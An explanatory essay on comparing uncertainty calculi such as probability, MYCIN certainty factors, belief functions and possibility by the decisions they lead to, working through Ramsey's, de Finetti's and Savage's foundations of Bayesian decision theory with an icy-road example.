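# Comparing uncertainty calculi by the decisions they lead to, and how far Bayesian decision theory can serve as the common measure

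## What does it mean to compare uncertainty calculi by the decisions they lead to?

An uncertainty calculus represents degrees of uncertainty, usually as numbers, and has rules for combining them and updating them on new evidence. Probability is the oldest and most widely used calculus. In the 1970s and 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers devised or borrowed several others for expert systems, which were programs that applied if-then rules supplied by specialists to reach conclusions in a narrow field, such as diagnosing blood infections. Most such rules have exceptions, so the programs needed a way to handle uncertainty. A full probability distribution seemed impractical because m true-or-false propositions require 2^m − 1 separate numbers, or 1,023 for ten propositions.

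Each rival calculus soon had its partisans, and they had no common test. At a workshop in 1985 Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, proposed one: two representations of uncertainty are equivalent if they lead to the same decision. They added straight away that nobody could yet apply the test directly, because the calculi other than probability came without any agreed way of making decisions. (The papers of the early workshops on uncertainty in artificial intelligence went online in 2013, so several works of the 1980s carry that year.)

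### The main calculi

Wellman and Heckerman (2013) use "calculus" in their 1987 workshop paper, *The Role of Calculi in Uncertain Reasoning*, to mean a representation that attaches some measure of belief directly to propositions and has a small set of rules for deriving the measures of compound propositions. Six kinds of calculus are relevant here.

A probability distribution gives each state of the world a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers sum to 1. The probability of an event is the sum over the states in it. On the Bayesian view, the number measures one person's degree of belief, given what that person knows, and is defined by the bets they would accept. Someone whose probability of rain is 0.8 will pay up to 80 pence for a ticket worth a pound if it rains.

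Certainty factors come from MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s. They are numbers from −1 to 1, and experts attached one to each rule of the form "if E then H". A positive factor means that the evidence E raises belief in the hypothesis H, a negative one that E lowers it. MYCIN's designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, defined a positive factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

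CF(H, E) = [P(H | E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)]

For a negative factor the divisor is P(H). The program treated a rule's factor as fixed, whatever other evidence had already come in. Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the mid-1980s, showed that the definition does not allow this. For example, a hypothesis might have probability 0.01, and a piece of evidence might be 99 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The evidence raises the probability to 0.5, so its factor is about 0.5. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength then raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.99, so its factor is 0.98.

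Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article first printed in 1992, repairs MYCIN's certainty factors by redefining them in terms of the likelihood ratio λ, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If a positive factor equals (λ − 1)/λ, MYCIN's rule for pooling evidence follows exactly from Bayes' theorem, provided the items of evidence are independent given H and given its negation. For example, factors of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to ratios of 2 and 10. The ratios multiply to 20, which corresponds to the pooled factor of 0.95. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found infinitely many other probabilistic interpretations that fit the designers' stated requirements.

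Fuzzy membership is the degree to which a thing belongs to a class with vague boundaries. In Wise and Henrion's illustration, a man of 48 inches belongs to the class of tall men to degree 0, a man of 84 inches belongs to degree 1, and men of heights in between belong to intermediate degrees. An intermediate degree need not reflect any uncertainty about the man's height, since one can know it to the inch and still hesitate to call him tall.

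A belief function spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of states. Weight on a set supports the claim that the true state is in that set, without favouring any member. The belief in an event is the sum of the weights on sets wholly inside the event, and its plausibility is 1 minus the belief in its negation. If all the weight is on single states, belief and plausibility are equal and the belief function is an ordinary probability. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the theory. Smets (2000) lists five models called "Dempster–Shafer theory" and blames the shared name for most of the confusion in the literature.

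A possibility measure gives each state a degree from 0 to 1, with at least one state at 1. The possibility of an event is the highest degree among its states, and its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually convex, that represents one state of uncertainty. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that the distributions in the set give it.

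### Acts, utilities and a road that may be icy

None of these definitions mentions choice. For that one needs the vocabulary of decision theory, which Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, lays out before he turns to belief functions. An act is an option open to the chooser, a state is a way the world may be, and an act yields an outcome in each state. A utility function puts a number on each outcome, higher for outcomes the chooser likes better. If p(s) is the probability of state s and u(f, s) the utility of what act f yields there, the expected utility of f is

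EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f, s)

with the sum running over all states. A decision rule takes a representation of uncertainty and a table of utilities, and returns the acts that the chooser may pick. The Bayesian rule returns those with the highest expected utility.

A small example about an icy road adapts a story from Shafer (2013), *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, another paper from the 1985 workshop. Fred speaks truthfully about 80% of the time; the other 20% he is careless and says whatever comes into his mind. In Shafer's version, Fred announces that the streets are slippery. The example here follows Wise and Henrion's retelling, in which Fred denies that there is ice. If he is truthful, the road is clear; if he is careless, it could be clear or icy. Fred's report therefore puts a weight of 0.8 on "clear" and 0.2 on "clear or icy", so belief in ice is 0 and its plausibility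 is 0.2.

The hearer can drive or take the train:

| | Road clear | Road icy |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 10 | −50 |
| Train | 3 | 3 |

For a Bayesian whose probability of ice is p, driving has expected utility 10(1 − p) − 50p, or 10 − 60p. That exceeds 3 only if p is below 7/60, about 0.117.

Fred's reliability alone does not fix p. The Bayesian also needs a probability of ice from before Fred spoke, say r, and the chance q that a careless remark of Fred's happens to be right. Shafer's formula, adapted to a Fred who says "clear", gives

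p = 0.2r(1 − q) / [0.8(1 − r) + 0.2(1 − r)q + 0.2r(1 − q)]

With r at one half, this reduces to 0.2(1 − q). If careless remarks are right half the time, p is 0.1, driving is worth 4, and the Bayesian drives. If they are right a quarter of the time, p is 0.15, driving is worth 1, and the Bayesian takes the train. So the decision can depend on q, the number Shafer thought people would be least able to supply. A hearer probably has some other evidence about the weather, but few have data on how often Fred's careless remarks happen to be true.

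Without r and q, the belief function still puts limits on the value of driving. If the uncommitted 0.2 all goes to ice, driving is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. If it all goes to "clear", driving is worth 10. The train is worth 3, which lies between those limits, so choosing between driving and the train requires a further rule.

### What 0.8 can mean

The same problem shows why nobody can compare calculi by comparing their numbers directly. Suppose an adviser attaches 0.8 to the claim that the road is clear, and the hearer has to work out which calculus the adviser uses. For the certainty factors in the table below, suppose also that the hearer initially thought ice and no ice equally likely.

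| 0.8 for "clear", read as | Consequence for ice | Value of driving (train: 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Probability 0.2 | −2, so the train |
| Belief, with the rest uncommitted | Belief 0, plausibility 0.2 | Between −2 and 10 |
| Lower probability, with upper probability 1 | Probability anywhere from 0 to 0.2 | Between −2 and 10 |
| Certainty factor, MYCIN's original definition | Probability 0.1 | 4, so drive |
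| Certainty factor, Heckerman's likelihood ratio | Probability 1/6 | 0, so the train |
| Possibility | Possibility 1 | No expected utility without a further rule |
| Fuzzy membership | None | None |

The two rows for certainty factors lead to opposite decisions, even though they use the same calculus, the same factor of 0.8 and the same prior. Under MYCIN's original definition, the factor removes 80% of the doubt, so the probability of ice falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Under Heckerman's reading, a factor of 0.8 is a likelihood ratio of 5, which turns even odds into five to one against ice, a probability of about 0.17. A different prior would change both rows, because a certainty factor measures a change in belief, while a decision depends on the resulting belief. The two are easy to confuse in practice. According to Horvitz and Heckerman, MYCIN's builders collected absolute degrees of belief from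 experts and entered them as if they were changes.

Even the two rows that agree are less alike than they look. A Bayesian who thought ice more likely than not before hearing Fred, and who expects his careless remarks to be wrong, can give ice a probability above 0.2, so the plausibility of 0.2 is not an upper bound. With r = 0.6 and q = 0, the formula gives about 0.27. *Belief in Belief Functions* (2013), a workshop paper, traces such gaps to conditioning. It gives two examples with identical belief functions but different Bayesian distributions, and explains that they differ because a belief function does not condition on evidence for which no one has specified probabilities.

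### Wise and Henrion's argument

If the numbers have no common meaning, perhaps their consequences do. Wise and Henrion's reasoning takes up a single paragraph of their paper. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The purpose of an expert system, presumably, is to lead to better decisions.
2. Two representations of uncertainty that lead to the same decision are therefore operationally equivalent, whatever their numbers mean.
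3. Decisions can reveal probabilities. A person who chooses coherently, in line with the axioms from which expected utility follows, acts as though guided by probabilities, even without having any in mind (a theorem that L. J. Savage published in 1954).
4. If a non-probabilistic calculus had its own integrated theory of decision, one could therefore match its states of uncertainty to the probabilities that produce the same decisions.
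5. The non-probabilistic calculi had no agreed theory of that kind.
6. Direct comparison was therefore impossible.

They then converted the other calculi's numbers into probabilities with simple formulas and measured the errors, which is a different and weaker kind of comparison.

The historical premise that no agreed theory of decision existed is well supported, at least for belief functions. Shafer's 1976 book covers how to represent and combine evidence but, as Denœux notes, does not discuss decisions. Shafer wrote a paper on the subject in the early 1980s, but it stayed unpublished for decades. *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* (Strat, 2013), a 1989 workshop paper, still described the theory as lacking a formal procedure for choosing, and then proposed one.

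It is easier to offer a decision procedure than to get agreement on one. Denœux illustrates this with an investor who knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur. The investor has four stocks to choose from, after discarding a fifth that another stock beats or equals in every scenario. Judging each stock by its worst payoff favours the first, and judging by the best payoff favours the third. The fourth has both the highest average payoff across the three scenarios and the highest midpoint between best and worst. Minimising the largest regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best stock's payoff in the same scenario, favours the second. Each of the four stocks therefore wins under some rule, although the payoffs and the investor's ignorance are the same throughout.

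So a calculus leads to decisions only when it is paired with a decision rule. That makes Wise and Henrion's conclusion a little too strong. In 1985 one could have picked a rule for belief functions and compared its choices with those of expected utility. But one could not have treated the result as a judgment of belief functions themselves, since a defender could always reject the rule.

Agreement on a theory of decision also doesn't guarantee a match to probability, because the match requires coherent choices and the theory need not produce them. If everyone who used belief functions valued each act at its worst expected utility, then after Fred's report they would pay 0.8 for a ticket worth 1 if the road is clear, and nothing for a ticket worth 1 if it is icy. No single probability of ice fits both prices, since a Bayesian's two prices would sum to 1. Universal agreement on the rule would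 therefore not have supplied the correspondence that Wise and Henrion wanted. They do write that the decision-maker must choose coherently, but they apply this condition only to the person and leave it out when they discuss the calculus.

Probability has an advantage in this comparison, as Henrion (1986) acknowledges in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, because bets give it an operational definition and expected utility turns it into a choice. A measure that has neither is hard to test even by experiment. Henrion cites a 1977 study in which people judged how plausibly something belonged to two fuzzy classes at once. Multiplying the separate plausibilities, as one multiplies probabilities of independent events, fitted the answers better than taking the smaller of the two, which is the rule of fuzzy set theory. But Henrion warns that such comparisons are hard to make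 convincing while the measure has no operational definition, and a critic could fairly ask what the subjects' numbers were supposed to measure.

### The same decisions over which problems?

Wise and Henrion write of two representations leading to "the same decision", in the singular. Taken literally, this test is too easy to pass. In the road example, a Bayesian with probability 0.01 of ice and another with 0.11 both drive when the train has utility 3, although their opinions are not equivalent. If the train's utility rises to 9, only the first still drives, because driving has an expected utility of 9.4 for the first and 3.4 for the second.

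Operational equivalence therefore has to be relative to a stated range of decision problems. Two representations, each with its decision rule, are equivalent over a range if their rules permit the same set of acts in every problem in it. A rule that permits both driving and taking the train differs from one that permits only driving, even if both choosers end up driving. How strict the relation is depends on the range. If the train's utility can take any value between −50 and 10, the probability of ice at which a Bayesian switches from driving to the train takes every value from 0 to 1, so two Bayesians agree in every problem only if their probabilities are identical. If the train's utility is instead fixed at −60, driving is better even on ice, and all representations agree as long as their rules exclude any act that is worse than another in every state.

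The range of decisions considered matters in practice to anyone building a system. Henrion reports an early test in which Shortliffe and Buchanan compared MYCIN's way of combining evidence with a probabilistic model. They found that, on average, MYCIN gave strong evidence about half the weight it should have. This may have done little harm, because MYCIN chose by comparing certainty factors with one another, and halving them all doesn't change their order. But the same error could have changed the decisions of a program that weighed the chance of an infection against the side effects of a drug. In a quarter of the cases, the certainty factor also moved in the wrong direction, which could change the order.

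### Tests other than decisions

Wise and Henrion's paper lists other criteria besides decisions: how easily a system's builders can implement a calculus, obtain the judgments it needs from experts and understand its conclusions, and how much computation it requires. These criteria can conflict. Certainty factors took little computation, but their rules go from symptom to disease, whereas physicians, as Heckerman points out, prefer to judge how likely a symptom is given the disease.

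Shafer judged arguments differently. On his view, a degree of belief gets its meaning from a comparison with a standard example involving known chances, and the better argument is the one whose example fits the available evidence more closely. If the hearer has good grounds for r and q, the Bayesian argument about the road is more convincing because it uses more evidence. If r and q are guesses, the belief-function argument is more convincing. Shafer denies that the Bayesian formula gives the correct probability whether or not anyone knows the inputs, because Fred's careless talk may not fit a picture of chance at all, in which case there is no correct q to be ignorant of. This is a reason to distrust a number, but it doesn't settle whether the hearer should take the train.

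Wellman and Heckerman make the fullest case for looking beyond decisions. They imagine a robot physician whose basic task is what they call the one-shot decision, choosing a treatment now with the options, states, probabilities and utilities all specified. They accept nearly all of the Bayesian position for this task, agreeing that anything less than a full set of probabilities and utilities may fail to justify a choice and that anything more is unnecessary. But a physician rarely works like that. The robot may read up on the disease, wait and see, or consult a colleague, and it then has to describe the patient at a suitable level of detail and explain its advice to someone who doubts it. Its builders have to merge the opinions of several experts and revise the program later. One medical program that Wellman and Heckerman discuss gave coma a prior probability of 0.05. That is absurdly high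 for the general public and perhaps right for the program's intended patients, but its knowledge base didn't define who those patients were.

Some of this work needs distinctions that don't matter to a one-shot decision. Suppose that in one case a single piece of evidence supports a group of diseases, and in another several weaker pieces each support one disease in the group. A Bayesian can end with the same probabilities in both cases and would choose the same treatment, so the two states of belief are operationally equivalent. But a colleague who asks why the robot believes what it does should get a different answer in each case. Belief functions distinguish the two cases. Wellman and Heckerman consider this an advantage, but they add that belief functions miss other structure in the evidence, and that there was little empirical support for any particular way of recording such structure.

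Wellman and Heckerman conclude that no single calculus should have to serve all these tasks. This weakens Wise and Henrion's position less than it first appears to, because Wellman and Heckerman still want the program to build a decision model, stated in probabilities and utilities, when a choice is due. Other parts of the program would handle explanation and the upkeep of knowledge. They argue that limiting the calculus to decisions strengthens the case for the Bayesian one, since many of the reasons for inventing rivals had to do with the other tasks. One could try to apply the decision test to every task by treating explanation as a decision too, with each possible explanation as an act and the listener's understanding as part of the utility. Wellman and Heckerman accept that this is possible in theory, but reject it because it discards the special structure of such tasks and because nobody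 could build the resulting model.

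## How can coherent choices reveal probabilities?

Wise and Henrion's test assumes that an observer can work out which probabilities would lead to a person's coherent choices. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently found ways to do this with bets. Savage's 1954 theorem went further and derived both the probabilities and the utilities from a person's preferences.

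### Reading a probability off a price

A single choice reveals little about a person's probabilities. If the hearer of Fred's report maximises expected utility, her decision to drive when the train has utility 3 shows only that her probability of ice is below 7/60. To find her exact probability, an observer has to vary one of the options until the hearer has no preference between them.

A ticket that pays £1 if the road is icy, and nothing otherwise, will serve. The observer offers her either the ticket or a sure sum of money, and keeps changing the sum. Suppose she prefers the ticket to £0.02, prefers £0.30 to the ticket, and is indifferent at £0.10. At that point the two options have the same expected utility. If p is her probability of ice,

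u(£0.10) = p · u(£1) + (1 − p) · u(£0)

and therefore

p = [u(£0.10) − u(£0)] / [u(£1) − u(£0)]

If every extra penny is worth the same to her, p is 0.1. Driving then has utility 4, so the observer can predict that she will drive if the train has utility 3 and take the train if it has utility 5.

But she may not answer honestly, because if she expects to buy the ticket, she has a reason to name a low price. De Finetti's betting scheme deals with this by having her name the price before the other party decides whether she buys or sells. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare this to letting one child cut a cake and the other choose. If she thinks the ticket is worth £0.10 but names £0.06, she may have to sell it at £0.06, an expected loss of £0.04. The scheme works only if she can't guess which side of the bet she will be on. If she knows that the other party thinks ice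 almost impossible, she can expect to be the buyer, so she can safely name a low price.

In the second edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) describes a device, suggested by W. Allen Wallis, that needs no opponent. The person ranks all the options, the investigator draws two at random, and the person receives whichever she ranked higher. Here the options would be the ticket and every sum from £0.01 to £0.99. Misplacing the ticket in her ranking can't gain her anything, and it may leave her with the option she likes less.

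The assumption about the value of money is harder to remove. Suppose the ticket pays £100 and she is indifferent between it and a sure £10. If utility is proportional to money, her probability of ice is again 0.1. But if her utility grows with the square root of her winnings, the formula gives √10/√100, or about 0.32. Her indifference is therefore consistent with both a probability at which she would drive and one at which she would take the train.

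Small stakes reduce the problem, because over a small range most people's utility is close to proportional to money. Ramsey saw a difficulty with small stakes too, which he called "reluctance to bother about trifles". Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, thinks one can usually find a stake large enough to make the person think but too small to hurt them, and he prefers such money bets to measuring utility. These bets may be good enough for a psychologist measuring one belief, but they are less useful for applying the result to icy roads and infections, where the outcomes are neither small nor sums of money.

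### Ramsey's measurement of utility

Ramsey's 1926 essay *Truth and Probability* infers probabilities from choices without relying on money. This seems circular, since inferring a probability from a choice requires knowing utilities, and inferring utilities from choices between gambles requires knowing probabilities. Ramsey avoids the circle by finding one proposition whose probability he can establish without knowing any utilities.

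He calls a proposition ethically neutral if the person doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it is true. Whether a coin tossed in another town came up heads is probably neutral for the hearer, unless she has money on it. Let x and y be two outcomes that she does not value equally, and offer her two gambles:

- x if heads, y if tails
- y if heads, x if tails

If she is indifferent between them, her degree of belief in heads is one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give the algebra. Writing b for her degree of belief in heads, indifference means that

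b · u(x) + (1 − b) · u(y) = b · u(y) + (1 − b) · u(x)

which rearranges to (2b − 1) · [u(x) − u(y)] = 0. Since u(x) and u(y) differ, b must be one half. Neutrality matters because otherwise x with heads might be worth more to her than x with tails, and the terms would not cancel.

The observer can then use the coin to measure her utilities. He sets the scale by giving a drive on a clear road the value 10 and a drive on ice the value −50. If she finds a third outcome exactly as good as a coin toss between those two, its value is halfway between theirs, at −20. An outcome as good as a toss between that one and the clear drive has the value −5, and an outcome as good as a toss between the one at −5 and the clear drive has the value 2.5. The next midpoint is 6.25. If she likes the train slightly more than the outcome at 2.5 and much less than one at 6.25, the observer knows roughly what the train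 is worth to her, and further halvings bring the estimate as close to 3 as anyone wants. The values 10 and −50 are arbitrary, like the zero and unit on a thermometer.

Once the driver's utilities are known, the observer can find her probability of ice, p, without a monetary bet. The observer varies the sure alternative to driving until she is indifferent between the two. The utility of that alternative, t, then equals the expected utility of driving, 10 − 60p, so p = (10 − t)/60. If she is indifferent when t is 4, her probability of ice is 0.1.

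Gillies doubts that anyone could carry this out. He finds the pleasures of an hour's swimming and an hour's reading too different in kind to compare, and he considers it fantasy that a person could rank every possible course of the world, as Ramsey suggests. This is a fair objection to the range of comparisons Ramsey assumes people can make, but the reasoning about the coin still works wherever a person does have preferences.

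A more serious limit is that the method assumes that people maximise expected utility. In 1926 Ramsey treated this as a rough psychological theory of how people act. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short postscript to the essay, he instead treated probability as a consistency condition on that theory. The change matters because anyone who has a point of indifference will yield a number, whether or not they maximise anything. A hearer who values each bet at its worst expected utility after Fred's report has such points, although no single probability fits her prices for both "clear" and "icy". One price therefore isn't enough to reveal a probability, because her prices for different events also have to be consistent with one another.

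### The Dutch book

De Finetti gave a reason why they should fit. In his scheme, as Gillies sets it out, a person chooses a number q for an event, called her betting quotient. The other party then chooses a stake S, positive or negative. She pays qS, and receives S if the event occurs. If S is negative, she is selling the bet. A Dutch book is a combination of stakes that makes her lose whatever happens, and her quotients are coherent if nobody can make one against her.

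Suppose that her quotient is 0.2 for "icy" and 0.9 for "clear", which sum to 1.1. The other party sets both stakes at £10, so that she buys one ticket for £2 and the other for £9:

| | Road icy | Road clear |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "icy", bought for £2 | +£8 | −£2 |
| Ticket on "clear", bought for £9 | −£9 | +£1 |
| Total | −£1 | −£1 |

She has paid £11 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay £10. If her quotients were 0.2 and 0.7, the other party would make both stakes negative, so she would sell the two tickets for £9 in total and have to pay out £10. She can avoid a sure loss only if her quotients sum to 1.

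The same kind of argument yields the multiplication law, P(A and B) = P(A | B) · P(B), where P(A | B) is her quotient for a bet on A that the parties call off, with money returned, if B is false. Let A be "the road is icy" and B be "Fred says the road is clear". Suppose she gives B a quotient of 0.5 and the conditional bet 0.2, but gives "A and B" 0.2 instead of the 0.1 the law requires. Then the other party can make her lose £1 whatever happens, by having her buy a £10 ticket on "A and B" for £2, sell a £10 conditional ticket for £2, and sell a £2 ticket on B for £1. If Fred says something else, the conditional bet is refunded, and she loses the £2 she paid for the first ticket but keeps the £1 she received for the third. If he says "clear", the first two tickets cancel whether or not the road is icy, and she pays £2 on the third, which she sold for £1.

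Conversely, if her quotients obey the laws of probability, nobody can make a Dutch book against her. For example, with quotients of 0.1 for "icy" and 0.9 for "clear" and any stakes S₁ and S₂, the other party gains 0.9(S₂ − S₁) if the road is icy and 0.1(S₁ − S₂) if it is clear. Weighted by her quotients, these gains average to zero, so they can't both be positive. The general proof is the same, because if the weights are never negative and sum to 1, a weighted average of positive gains can't be zero.

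Coherence does not determine which number to choose. A hearer with a quotient of 0.6 for ice is as coherent as one with 0.1, provided she gives "clear" 0.4, but she may still be badly informed. De Finetti used to have his students state quotients for Italian football matches. He let the porter join in, and the porter, who knew the most about football, nearly always did best.

The argument also requires a single price at which the person will both buy and sell. The hearer who looks at the worst case has no such price. She will pay at most £0.80 for a £1 ticket on "clear" and sell it for no less than £1. For "icy", she will pay nothing and sell for no less than £0.20. An opponent who sold her both tickets would collect at most £0.80 and owe £1, and one who bought both would pay at least £1.20 to receive £1. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her, even though her buying prices do not sum to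 £1. Calling her incoherent therefore requires a further reason why she should commit to a single price.

Adding the bets up also assumes that the person will accept together any bets she accepts separately, which is reasonable if utility is proportional to money and less so otherwise. For this reason, the forum post *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* objects that Dutch book arguments already seem to assume some notion of maximising expected utility. Pawitan and Lee likewise find the result too narrow to support Bayesian statistics, which has to deal with loss functions of every shape.

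### Savage's postulates

De Finetti derived probability by taking utility as given, in the form of money. In their work on game theory in the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probability as given and derived utility. Savage later assumed neither and started with a person's preferences among acts. He counted every possible assignment of outcomes to states as an act, and laid down seven postulates about those preferences.

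Savage's first postulate is that preferences form a complete ordering. Of any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent, and if she does not prefer f to g and does not prefer g to h, then she does not prefer f to h. Savage admitted that he couldn't refute someone who rejected this as a matter of taste. He could only report that when he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and that one of the three preferences then vanished. He was less sure about completeness. Leaving some pairs of acts unranked would reflect the feeling of indecision, but he guessed that the idea would prove "a blind alley".

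Savage introduces the second postulate, the sure-thing principle, with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy. Pawitan and Lee point out that the formal postulate is different, because it compares four acts and the businessman has only two. It requires that a choice between two acts not depend on what they yield in states where they yield the same thing. Suppose the road may also be closed, in which case the hearer ends up on the train whether or not she sets out to drive. If she prefers driving when the train would be cold in that event, she should still prefer it when the train would be warm, because the change affects both acts equally.

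Next, tastes must be independent of the state. If she prefers one outcome to another, learning which event has occurred must not reverse the preference. Savage considers a person who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic, and who would want the suit only if there is water nearby. He counts as outcomes things like a refreshing swim, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while one's friends swim, rather than the suit and the racket themselves. The postulate therefore requires the modeller to describe outcomes fully. It also excludes utilities that depend on the state, which affect whether the revealed probability is unique.

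The fourth postulate is that the prize must not affect which event she treats as more likely. If she would rather stake a pound on "clear" than on "icy", she must also prefer to stake a penny, or a holiday, on "clear". The fifth requires that she prefer at least one outcome to another, which only excludes a person who is indifferent between all outcomes.

The sixth postulate requires the states to be fine enough. If she prefers one act to another, it must be possible to divide the states into events so small that changing either act's outcome on any one of them, to any outcome, would not change her preference. "Icy" and "clear" are too coarse, but she can toss a coin many times and treat each combination of road condition and toss sequence as a separate state. Savage thought that with enough tosses anyone would accept the postulate, and the coin need not be fair. The postulate also excludes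 infinitely bad outcomes. If a fatal crash were infinitely bad, making it the outcome of her preferred act for just one sequence of a hundred tosses would still change her preference.

The last postulate covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. If she doesn't prefer act f to any outcome act g might yield, she doesn't prefer f to g.

Not all of these postulates are requirements of rationality. The sixth is mostly about how rich the person's world is, and completeness requires opinions on acts that nobody has ever considered. Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, wrote that it would be most unusual if postulates strong enough to guarantee numerical measures were also beyond question as principles of rationality.

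### From preferences to numbers

Savage gets from these postulates to expected utility in three stages, which one can follow in the road example.

The first stage turns preferences over bets into an ordering of events by likelihood. Savage imagines a man holding two unbroken eggs, one brown and one white. An observer offers him a dollar if he picks an egg and it proves good, and promises to replace both eggs with good ones in any case, so that his choice doesn't depend on which egg he would rather eat. If he picks the brown egg, it is more probable to him that the brown one is good. In the same way, an event A is less likely than B for the hearer if she would rather have a prize depend on B than on A. The postulate about prizes ensures that her choice is the same whichever prize the observer uses.

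The first five postulates ensure that this ordering behaves much like probability. It is complete and transitive, nothing is less likely than the impossible event, and adding the same event to both A and B never changes their order if it overlaps neither. But an ordering with these properties may not match any assignment of probabilities, even when there are finitely many states. De Finetti had asked whether it always would, and a footnote in Savage's second edition credits Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg with settling the question in 1959.

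The second stage therefore needs the fine states. Suppose the hearer regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses as equally likely. The observer asks her whether she would rather stake a prize on ice or on some number of these sequences. If she prefers ice to any 102 of them but prefers any 103 to ice, her probability of ice lies between 102/1,024 and 103/1,024, or about 0.0996 to 0.1006. Twenty tosses would narrow this to within a millionth. Savage's proof generalizes this method by dividing the states into n nearly equal parts, counting how many of them together are no more likely than the event, dividing by n, and letting n grow. The limit is a probability, and the only one that fits the ordering, since any other number would rank ice wrongly against some collection of sequences.

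The third stage recovers utility from choices between gambles whose probabilities are now known, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done. The observer offers the hearer a choice between the train and a gamble with two possible outcomes, one as good as the clear drive and one as bad as the icy drive. If she is indifferent when the bad outcome has probability 7/60, the train's utility is 10 × 53/60 − 50 × 7/60 = 3. Driving is itself a gamble between those two outcomes, so she drives if she thinks ice is less likely than an event with that probability, which is why 7/60 was the dividing line in the road example.

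Put together, the stages give the theorem, which Pawitan and Lee state as follows. A person's preferences satisfy the seven postulates if and only if there is a unique probability P and a bounded utility function u such that, for all acts f and g,

f is not preferred to g exactly when EU(f) ≤ EU(g)

where P supplies the probabilities in EU. "Bounded" means that utilities stay between two fixed limits. P also has to be finely divisible, so that any event contains a part with half its probability, or a third, or any other fraction. The theorem guarantees the addition law only for finitely many events at a time. Savage knew of no argument from rational preference for extending it to infinitely many, however convenient that would be for mathematicians.

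### What "as if" means

The theorem concerns the pattern of a person's preferences, not how she arrives at them. She may choose by habit or feel and may never have heard of probability, but if her preferences satisfy the postulates, an observer can still calculate P and u and use them to predict her choice between any two acts. In this sense she acts as if maximising expected utility. Savage thought it important that decisions between acts, rather than answers to questions about feelings, should in principle settle what a person prefers.

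Whether she really has those degrees of belief is a separate question. To get from the one to the other takes a further premise, which Briggs, in the lecture notes *Day 2*, calls the reality condition. It holds that anyone whom a probability function can describe in this way actually believes things to the degrees the function gives. Savage's proof does not support this condition, but Wise and Henrion don't need it, because a probability that reproduces the decisions is enough for their purpose. Even a program that stores certainty factors could be assigned such probabilities, if its recommendations satisfied the postulates. But the theorem requires preferences over all acts, including bets on long sequences of coin tosses, and a program that only recommends antibiotics has no preferences about such bets. Its recommendations could at best narrow its implied probabilities to a range, as the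 hearer's one decision to drive did.

People's actual preferences often violate the postulates, too. Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known examples for subjective probability in 1961, and *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* traces the debate over them. Savage himself violated the sure-thing principle when he first answered a problem posed by the economist Maurice Allais. On reflection, he changed one of his answers and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

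Savage could respond like that because he treated the postulates like the laws of logic. Anyone who accepts the axioms of mathematics is committed to a particular ten-thousandth digit of π, but nobody would predict that a given person can recite it. Logic helps people catch inconsistencies in their beliefs, even though it describes those beliefs poorly. Savage wanted his postulates mainly to "police" his own decisions in the same way. He didn't need real bets for this, because asking himself what he would do was enough. Wise and Henrion take the same view, and call the proofs prescriptive rather than descriptive.

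*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) argues that Savage's case for the postulates as norms relies heavily on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. Even if that criticism of the norm fails, the experiments matter for measurement. An adviser can tell an incoherent client to revise her preferences until they satisfy the postulates, and then infer a probability from them. That probability describes the client after the revision and may not have been implicit in her earlier choices. If she could have revised her preferences in several ways, as Savage could have changed either of his answers to Allais, different revisions may lead to different probabilities.

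## Do Bayesian choices reveal only one probability?

Suppose the hearer has revised her preferences so that they satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates. His theorem then assigns her exactly one probability, but only if we assume that each outcome is worth as much to her in one state as in another. Without that assumption, many probabilities fit her choices equally well.

### When a prize is worth more in one state

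Consider an act that yields x if the road is icy and y if it is clear. One observer gives each state a probability of 1/2 and uses the same utility function u in both. A second gives "icy" a probability of 1/3 and "clear" 2/3, but counts every outcome as worth twice as much on an icy road as on a clear one. They calculate the act's expected utility as follows:

First observer: ½ · u(x) + ½ · u(y)

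Second observer: ⅓ · 2u(x) + ⅔ · u(y) = ⅔ · u(x) + ⅔ · u(y)

The second figure is always 4/3 of the first, so the observers rank every act alike, and no choice between acts could show which observer is right. Only the product of a state's probability and its utilities affects the ranking, so an observer can raise the probability of any possible state and scale down its utilities to compensate.

The same is true of the road example. Here are two descriptions of one driver:

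| | Probability | Utility of driving | Utility of the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description: clear | 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
| First description: icy | 0.1 | −50 | 3 |
| Second description: clear | 0.8 | 11.25 | 3.375 |
| Second description: icy | 0.2 | −25 | 1.5 |

Under both descriptions, driving has an expected utility of 4 and the train 3, so she drives. With the original utilities and a probability of 0.2, she would have taken the train.

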